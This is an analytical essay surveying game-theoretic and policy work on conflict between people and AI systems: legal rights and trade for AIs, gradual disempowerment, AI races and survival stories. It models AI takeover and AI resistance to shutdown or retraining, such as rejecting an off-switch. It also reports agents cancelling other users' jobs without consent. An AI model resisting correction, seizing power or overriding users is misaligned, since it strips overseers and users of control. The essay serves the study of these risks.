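Goldstein suggests creating focal points by distinguishing clearly between civilian and military AI, publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of computers, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a border to respect and give the machines something to lose. But conceding it would also shift power toward the machines by giving them a base.

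Creating an AI state would also conflict with some of his other proposals. He wants AI systems to have varied designs and to feel loyal to existing human states so that they find it harder to unite against people, and an AI state would make uniting easier. Either approach could reduce the risk of war, but a government would have to choose between them. Varied designs are safer to try first because they are easier to reverse.

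Goldstein also hopes to extend the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, by making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or helping them build their own. Baliga and Sjöström report that one explanation for this peace is that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, since defeat could remove them from office. But the evidence comes from human states, and nobody knows whether the leaders of an AI state would have similar worries. Voting also works badly if a voter can make a thousand copies of itself before an election. Another proposal would give AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain more from peace through trade.

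Limits on capability growth are the best supported of these remedies because they act directly on power shifts. In the two-round example, keeping people's later chance of winning at 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.3 was enough to make peace possible. Slowing a shift can help even if the shift ends up just as large. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, suppose both sides value next year 95% as much as this year and would suffer equally from a war, and the machines' chance of winning will rise from 20% to 50%. If it rises in a single year, lasting peace is possible only if the two sides' combined losses from war would be at least 5.6 times what the disputed resource produces in a year. If it rises by two percentage points a year for 15 years, combined losses of about one year's production are enough.

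A limit of this kind would have to be set before machines are strong enough to resist it. After that, it would be one more thing to bargain over, and the machines would have the same reason to reject it as to reject an off-switch. The limit would also have to bind rival states. A government that suspects another of secretly exceeding it has reason to fear a shift in power between them, and might attack the other country's data centres before that shift happens.

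## Whether trade and legal rights could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein think property and contract rights for AI systems could ease the commitment problem between people and machines. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Corporations can already do all three, though they aren't human and pursue goals of their own.

### Why each side would attack

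In Salib and Goldstein's basic game, people and machines each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Machines attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side has reason to make its attack permanent, because an opponent that is only partly defeated could strike back. The table lists people's payoff first.

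| | Machines attack | Machines leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave machines alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the machines are peaceful, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If the machines attack, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. People therefore do better by attacking whatever the machines do, and the same is true for the machines. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

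Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and machines into this game. An AI's earnings belong to the company that owns it, so the company loses out whenever the AI spends computing time on its own goals. A system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than one that shares 80%, so the company has a strong reason to replace the first with the second. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone could be harmed if the AI retaliates.

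The payoffs are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded less than 3,000, for example, peace could be stable without any new rights. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so the game is more useful for testing remedies than for predicting war.

### Why punishment and protection fail

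Legal punishment, such as a fine or a prison sentence, wouldn't deter an AI from harming people if it already expected its owner to delete it, because it would have nothing more to lose.

A right not to be shut down would give the AI something to lose. People could still make it work almost entirely for them, but they couldn't destroy it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this raises the AI's payoff for obeying to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to war, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. The result is an unpleasant kind of peace. If people stopped exploiting the AI, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

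This peace is also fragile. The AI needs a payoff of more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to keep exploiting it, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to divide. If attacking a peaceful opponent gave a payoff of 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would give both sides enough.

The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Everything this right gives the AI comes at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw the right, especially if they expected the AI to become more powerful later.

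### What trade adds

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts between humans and AIs. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If either side broke the agreement, the other could sue, and the loss would be small enough for a court to remedy. A contract not to go to war wouldn't help, because the winner could ignore it and there might be no court left to enforce it.

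The other two rights make contracts worth having. Without property rights, a government or former owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned. Without the right to sue over injuries, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, since they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

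In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed trade gives both sides 3. A successful attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends trade, whereas peace allows trade to continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore raise the payoff for mutual peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000 and leave the other payoffs unchanged.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value that a party places on later rewards. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only up to a point. If the chance that trading stops for good after each trade is above 0.06%, even a series with no fixed end is worth less than 5,000 on average. The 0.06% figure isn't a realistic threshold, because trades could be very frequent and some could be worth far more than 3. But it does show that a long future of trade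 is valuable only if both sides expect to reach it.

Salib and Goldstein also assume, in effect, that a party that attacks loses everything it had gained from trade and keeps only the attack payoff. In the appendix, each of three trades is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so peace is worth 12 in total. But a machine that traded twice, kept its 8 and then attacked successfully would have 18. Past gains give neither side a reason to stay peaceful, so the incentive depends on how much trade is still to come. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this problem when they say that cooperation requires a game with no known last round. If both sides could foresee a date after which people would have nothing to sell, the machines would have a reason to attack then, and people would have a reason to attack first.

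### Why trust is still necessary

Once the payoff from peace exceeds 5,000, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, like the choice between limited and total war. Saklakov gets a similar result in a separate game, where peace can be stable if an AI would do worse by fighting people who trusted it.

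How much trust the two sides need depends on how valuable trade is. Let P be the payoff from peace and q the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Staying peaceful is worth qP, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Peace is the better choice if

q > 1,000 / (P − 4,000)

| Payoff from peace with trade | Confidence needed that the other side will be peaceful |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
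| 6,000 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 25% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that peace passes a standard test called risk dominance, which in this game means that peace is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to attack or not. That requires a payoff above 6,000, so "more than 5,000" isn't enough. They expect the gains from trade to be far larger than this. If so, peace would require only fairly modest trust.

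They also think the law can help create trust. They advise granting the rights as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit, well before the systems are dangerous. People could exploit a weak AI instead, so sharing the gains with it would be a costly way to show that they mean to cooperate. Much of that cost would fall on the companies that paid to train the AI, so they would have a strong reason to oppose the law.

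Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Trade does not guarantee peace, however, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both sides also needed to buy things that other people made, which machines might not need to do.

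### What people could sell to better workers

Even if machines become better than people at every job, they could still gain by hiring people. The reason is comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in legal earnings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

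An AI can gain from trading with a person even if it does every job faster. Suppose an AI is ten times as fast as a person at repairing servers and a hundred times as fast at designing drugs. A repair that takes the person an hour would take six minutes of the AI's computing time. If the AI instead trades three minutes of drug design for the repair, it saves three minutes. In return for an hour of repairs, the person gets drug design that would have taken them five hours.

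Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade could become more valuable as AI improves, because an hour of the AI's time would be worth more. That depends on which tasks the AI gets better at. If it became ten times as fast at both jobs, it could repair the server in 36 seconds, so it would offer at most 36 seconds of drug design in exchange for the repair. The AI would do as much drug design in that time as it previously did in six minutes, so the person could get no more than before.

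The comparison with Alice also has a more serious flaw, because Alice can't copy herself. If she could rent a second Alice for $20 an hour, her tax return would cost $10, and Betty couldn't charge more than that. Betty takes an hour to do the return, so if she needs $15 an hour for food and rent, she can't live on the work. She might still be better off with $10 than with nothing, and Alice would gain from any price below $10. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade could benefit both sides, but wages can still fall below what a person needs to survive if a machine copy can do the same work for less.

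The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, answers that if chips are scarce and every chip is busy with extremely valuable work, nobody can rent a copy of Alice for $20. People don't need AI chips to live, so machines could save chips by hiring people and pay them well in things machines can provide cheaply. Energy is different, because people need it too. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, an AI might prefer to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

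They add that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage by inventing fusion power, after which chips would be scarce again. But the same AI could presumably build chip factories. High wages would then require demand for computing to keep growing faster than supply for as long as people need to earn a living. That could happen, since some goals, such as finding prime numbers, can use any amount of computing, but it is a lot to rely on when being wrong would mean war.

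People may also stay better than machines at a few jobs for longer than expected, perhaps because robots are clumsy or training data is hard to get. And people who own land or shares could live without working, even if wages became a small share of total income. But human property gives machines less reason to keep the peace than human labour does. Salib and Goldstein point out that the trade in resources ends once people have sold the ones machines want.

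### If machines could simply take everything

Machines that could seize everything people own might see no reason to trade for it. Salib and Goldstein reply that war would be worthwhile for the machines only if they could win with almost no losses, before people could damage the factories and power stations the machines wanted. Victory would also have to bring them more than years of trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could make an attack less worthwhile with an off-switch that works only some of the time, or with a system that cripples the production of advanced chips if machines take over.

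They concede that rights wouldn't restrain a high-power system. Their argument that trade would deter weaker systems is stronger for extermination than for conquest. They count permanent disempowerment as an attack, but assume that any attack would end trade because war would kill the workers. A machine that took control without killing everyone could force people to repair its servers. Forced workers may do worse work than paid ones, but conquerors have often found them useful enough. If machines did too, the value of human labour would give them a much stronger reason to keep people alive than to leave them free.

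*Against Coercion* (2026) offers another reason for a superintelligence to keep its agreements. It proposes a social contract under which AI systems would own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources they need to exist. Such systems would want the contract to protect them from each other as well as from people. The idea is promising if there are many rival systems of similar strength, because each would have an interest in enforcing the rules. But powerful parties can keep rules among themselves without extending them to anyone else, as European empires did when they made treaties with each other about African land that belonged to none of them.

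### Would rights make machines more dangerous?

An AI that can own property can buy chips, hire researchers and pay for political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny it the right to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight or to keep its activities private. The law could also forbid it from buying weapons or political influence and require it to report how it uses its computing power. Penalties for breaking these rules would have to reflect how much power the AI stood to gain, because the violation might not have hurt anyone yet.

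The rights would make these penalties possible, since an AI with money and contracts has something to lose. But a court can only fine an AI that is still too weak to refuse. Regulators would also have to notice a secret attempt to gain power before it succeeded, which would be difficult if the AI was better at hiding things than they were.

Salib and Goldstein's broader reply is that war is nearly certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it and make it more destructive. War is nearly certain if the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, but an AI with a poor chance of winning may do better to obey, at least for a while. If war isn't certain, granting rights is less clearly safer than withholding them. For example, if rights made people twice as likely to lose a war that did happen, rights would have to cut the chance of war by more than half to make people safer.

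Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights to weak systems adds little danger. If a system needed only some extra money to become a threat, they would say it was never weak. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide which systems are weak before giving them money. They expect that people would quickly withdraw the rights if an AI did something terrifying. That makes granting the rights less risky for people, but it also makes the rights less reassuring to a peaceful AI, which could lose them because of something another AI did.

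### Off-switches and responsibility

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would allow people to switch off an AI with rights, though some critics fear that a court would rule this unlawful. The paper notes that courts already balance one party's rights against another's and let governments restrict rights through fair procedures. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline temporarily without permanent harm. Pausing an AI and then holding a hearing would protect it much better than letting its owner delete it at will. In an emergency, though, people might have to switch off thousands of copies before a judge could hear the case.

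Pope Leo XIV (2026) objected to legal personhood for machines in his 30 October speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He called machines tools, not persons, and warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, attended the meeting, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

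Salib and Goldstein had already answered part of the objection in their article, which came out before the speech. They want to give AI systems rights for the sake of human safety, whether or not the systems have experiences or deserve moral concern. A corporation's legal right to own property likewise doesn't depend on its being able to suffer. They would welcome laws that hold people responsible for harm from AI, but they think such laws won't be enough once AI systems act without human oversight.

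The pope's worry about responsibility remains. Victims can sue a corporation even though it isn't human, but owners can protect their own money by putting a risky business in a separate company. A developer could likewise leave dangerous work to an AI that owned almost nothing, so a victim who won in court would collect very little. The AI could also have copied itself, and *Against Coercion* leaves open how the law should tell one digital agent from another. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by requiring AI systems to carry insurance and by keeping developers liable for harm they could have prevented. Both rules would still allow an AI to make contracts and own property.

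## How humans could lose influence without a fight

Trade protects people only as long as machines or their owners want something people can supply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar worry to society as a whole. It argues that companies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they couldn't function without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If machines could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions might slowly stop serving people, even if no AI system tried to seize power. The result would be disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's ability to steer events.

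### What institutions need from people

Employers pay people because they need the work done, and workers can demand better conditions because they can strike or leave. If AI did 98% of a company's work, a strike by its human employees might hardly disrupt it. People could also lose their role in business decisions, since a company whose managers check every purchase would be slower than a rival that lets AI decide.

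Governments depend on people's taxes, and income and payroll taxes have supplied about four-fifths of US federal revenue in recent years. They also need officials to carry out their policies and soldiers to defend them, and those people can refuse. A government that taxed a few AI companies and used machines as clerks and police would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The nearest existing comparison is countries whose governments are funded mainly by oil. Many of them are autocracies, perhaps partly because their rulers don't need to tax the public. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of revenue doesn't have to ruin institutions that already work.

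Culture also depends on people, because until now a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children has tended to die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes mostly critical of the paper, accepts that this limit would weaken if machines did the work. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and could learn what holds their attention whether or not it was good for them.

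When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the others. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns, lawsuits or newspapers. A government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to protect their savings. And people who get their news and companionship from AI may come to see human decision-making as slow and careless, and vote to let AI make more of the decisions. These links could also work in people's favour. Voters who still have power can tax machine income and share it out, and people with money can pay for the news and art they value. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce human influence, because a company or state that keeps people in jobs that machines do better will fall behind one that doesn't.

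### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms will weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

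Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments respond with more surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments add still more. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others worse. She compares this to a power cut in which one failed station brings down others across the grid. She allows for partial recoveries, so her hypothesis requires damage to build up faster than people can repair it.

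Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen in a society that seemed to be working well. People would notice the blackouts and unemployment in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Under gradual disempowerment, train service might improve every year while passengers had less and less say over the routes. A government that watched only for crises could miss this loss of influence.

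### Why rivals hand over control

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains why companies would hand so much over to AI. The world produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and a company that could replace human labour might capture a large share of that. Countries also want economic and military advantages. He adds that each competitor thinks it would use the power best. He expects them all to be disappointed, because he thinks AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its builders.

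Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one side can win. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and if that led China to do the same, the United States could lose a race it had helped to start. Fear of being overtaken also encourages armies to delegate decisions to AI, since an army that waits for human approval at every step might expect to lose to one that doesn't.

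War could become more likely because governments automate their weapons and misjudge each other. Several countries have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would comply. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could think they would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

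Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing research that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were obviously going through an intelligence explosion. Competition over AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

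A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to share what they learned. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Even careful developers would disagree about which systems were safe, so the least cautious one might decide for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 40%.

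How much risk a government should accept in a race to superintelligence depends partly on what the winner would gain. If superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, the first country to build it would have a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals might have to surrender. Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence.

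Even a highly reliable attack on a nuclear arsenal could leave some weapons intact. Suppose a country has hidden 200 nuclear weapons on submarines and trucks, and an attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one. On average four would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than 2%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. But these figures assume that the weapons survive or fail independently. An attack on the communications that carry launch orders might disable many at once, and a superintelligence would presumably look for such weaknesses.

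Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if people can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Their reply is fair, but it isn't evidence that deterrence would fail. If Fearon is right, coming second is less dangerous than the racers fear, so they have less reason to risk building unsafe AI. But deterrence wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because a government can't use missiles to regain control of its own ministries.

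In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so faster development could make relations between states more stable. A shorter wait might well reduce miscalculation between governments, but it would also give them less time to learn whether they could safely rely on the AI.

It isn't clear that the United States and China are racing yet. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could start one. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for racing, that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. This assumes that China wouldn't attack first and that the leading country would be willing to slow down. A government that had treated speed as essential for years might find it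 very difficult to slow down.

### Would loyal AI advisers be enough?

Most people in these scenarios don't want to lose their influence, so they might resist if a loyal AI adviser explained what was happening. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would have the means to do so. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and other capital, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. People with money would also decide which films and ideas sold. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advice and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost their own power.

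These notes conclude that if AI is aligned, the main danger is extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. Their guess is that the disempowerment of everyone despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose influence, but it offers little comfort to people who own nothing. Even owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and someone who loses their savings can't go back to work if nobody needs workers. The notes also suggest that the process would be slow enough for people to respond to problems as they appeared. People would have to notice the problems while they still had enough votes or money to act.

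*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and probably better ones. Today, a person can sometimes outwit a large corporation because both rely on human brains. In future, a cheap personal AI might face a corporate one with far more computing power. A company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who wanted different things. The essay argues that personal AIs would help a little, but that people would also need a state committed to their interests.

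Experiments support the point about coordination. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when users who share a scarce resource each have their own AI agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients competing for clinic appointments, and groups sharing a food order or a booking. In each scenario, the study compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that could communicate with each other. It usually ran each version 20 times and tested up to five models.

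The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to move got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
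| Merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent could improve the total score by ignoring a user's wishes. In the group orders and bookings, users' requests nearly always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent could see the request at the time of purchase in only 47–67% of cases.

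Better rules solved many of these problems. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 group orders and bookings, 73% succeeded if the agent had to read its messages before paying, compared with about 46% without that rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But somebody has to write such rules and make every agent follow them, and users with competing interests may not agree on who that should be. A single agent for everyone would avoid some coordination problems, but whoever controlled it would decide whose requests came first. The experiment didn't test the reply's other claim, that a weak personal AI would lose to a stronger corporate one.

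Advisers built on the same model could also fail by making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Their average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The people did better partly because they increasingly took the road the agents avoided. That advantage would shrink if everyone relied on similar advisers.

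### What current figures show

If machines are replacing human labour, workers' share of income should fall. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

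The falling wage share fits the thesis but is weak evidence for it. The share peaked around 1970 and had fallen a long way before language models existed, so AI can't explain most of the decline. A smaller share also doesn't have to mean lower pay. If it falls from 50% to 49.6%, total pay still rises as long as total income grows by more than about 0.8%. Much of the remaining income goes to human owners, who can use it to defend their interests. And US unemployment was only 4.0% in November (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026), so employers still need people. A low wage share combined with a lasting fall in employment would be much stronger evidence.

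Another possible indicator is how much work people hand over to AI. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that a single tool, Claude Code, would write more than 20% of the code changes published on GitHub by the end of 2026. That would be a lot of delegation, but the figure doesn't show who decides what the code is for. A programmer who sets the goal and rejects bad results keeps more influence than one who approves whatever the tool produces.

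Voters can still refuse AI companies something those companies need. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

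These votes are good evidence that people still have political power, at least locally, but not that they can control AI in general. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes weren't a direct test of how people feel about losing influence. A company can also build in another town, and a local ban doesn't affect AI already in use in offices and ministries.

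The votes also illustrate an objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes each problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before anyone builds it, a break that Jedlička calls a social singularity. This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but the outcome might not be better, because a government facing unrest might rely more heavily on AI for surveillance and policing.

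Formal power is a poor guide to who is in charge. British monarchs must still approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. A president who signed whatever an AI drafted could end up with a similarly ceremonial job. However, the monarchy lost its power partly through conflict. Parliament's supporters executed one king in 1649, and its leaders helped to replace another in 1688. If today's leaders and voters are as reluctant to give up power as those kings were, a gradual transfer of power to AI may not be peaceful either.

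## The range of outcomes that philosophers consider

Machines as capable as people could lead to a lost war, a slow loss of influence, or lasting prosperity, or they could change much less than most people in the debate expect. Philosophers sort these futures by asking several questions, and answering one usually doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does very powerful AI arrive? | Yes; no, because it is too difficult; no, because people forbid it |
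| Who holds most of the power? | One AI system; one group of people using AI; many systems and groups |
| Do the AI systems' goals conflict with people's? | Badly; slightly; not at all |
| How quickly does power shift? | Within months; over decades |
| What happens to people? | They stay in charge; they share power; machines rule them; machines replace them |

A single misaligned system that suddenly took control might kill everyone or leave people alone on a reserve. These two futures differ only in the last row of the table, which is the row most people care about.

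*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by cause, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which matters more to someone trying to prevent a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) looks at outcomes instead, and treats extinction separately from the collapse of civilisation. This distinction is more important when deciding how much to give up to prevent a disaster.

The essay *varieties of doom* argues that when people ask how likely "doom" is, they often combine different bad outcomes and different threats under one word. Someone in 1900 could have believed there was a 20% chance that the greenhouse effect would end in doom without concluding that governments should ban heavy machinery.

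### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) looks for ways an argument that AI will destroy humanity could fail, whereas arguments about AI risk usually look for ways humanity could be destroyed. The premises are that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. The first premise fails if AI stops advancing before then, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if AI systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so (oversight).

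The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomes this reversal because it divides up the possibilities better. It also shifts the burden of proof to optimists, who now have to say which story they believe. Cappelen and colleagues find serious difficulties in all four stories.

A technical plateau would protect people only if it ruled out more than superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough. AI has also improved predictably with more computing power so far, which counts against a plateau. Defenders of this story answer that larger language models won't learn to plan and that developers will run short of human text to train them on. Those obstacles might last for decades, but Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years.

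A cultural plateau requires governments to agree that AI is extremely dangerous and then to give up its benefits. A country or company that continued would keep most of the rewards but share the risk with everyone. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people might still agree to a ban after long reflection, as they did with chattel slavery, or because AI systems persuaded them. Their third route is an accident, which would have to be large and clearly caused by AI. People would also have to believe that a small correction couldn't prevent the next one. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 don't meet this last condition, because Anthropic could correct the configuration mistake behind them.

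Preventing one AI accident could therefore make a worse one possible. Suppose that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, there is no ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to turn any accident or near miss that does occur into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. That would be a terrible policy, because people would certainly die and a ban might not follow.

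Alignment, as they define it, requires surprisingly little. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and ignored people would count as aligned. But such an AI would still need resources that people want, and it might resist control. If it left for space and didn't bother anyone, developers would build another that stayed. Companies also want AI workers that help them beat their rivals, so they have reason to give AIs goals that conflict with some people's goals. This last argument is weaker, because companies already employ people whose goals conflict with those of others, and the conflicts rarely become violent.

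Oversight is difficult because it has to keep working. Every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a switch, and small risks add up over time. If the chance of destruction were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving 50 years but only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000. For a 95% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the risk would have to be about one in 58,000 a year.

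Those figures assume that the risk stays constant. If it began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total risk would level off at about 18%. AI might help to improve safety that quickly. But Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to outpace safety from time to time, and think developers would use any extra margin of safety to build something more powerful. This is plausible, but nobody has much evidence about how people will behave over thousands of years.

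### Multiplying the chances

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. Then

chance of destruction = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Cappelen and colleagues try the formula on several imaginary people.

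| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, which makes the optimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will happen must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would otherwise succeed to put the risk below 5%.

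Svarc, who defends the alignment story, asks whether the difficulties rule out high confidence in each story. Being 75% confident in each isn't obviously unreasonable. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. They add that over thousands of years even nation states might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

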